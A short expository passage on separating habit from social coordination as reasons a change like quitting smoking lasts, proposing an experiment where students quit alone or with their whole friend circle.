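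Habit could also make a change last, since someone who has not smoked for a month may find it easier not to start again, whatever their friends do. To separate habit from coordination, researchers could ask some students to quit on their own and others to quit together with their whole circle of friends. Habit would keep both groups from starting again, but a second equilibrium would do so only for the circles that quit together.
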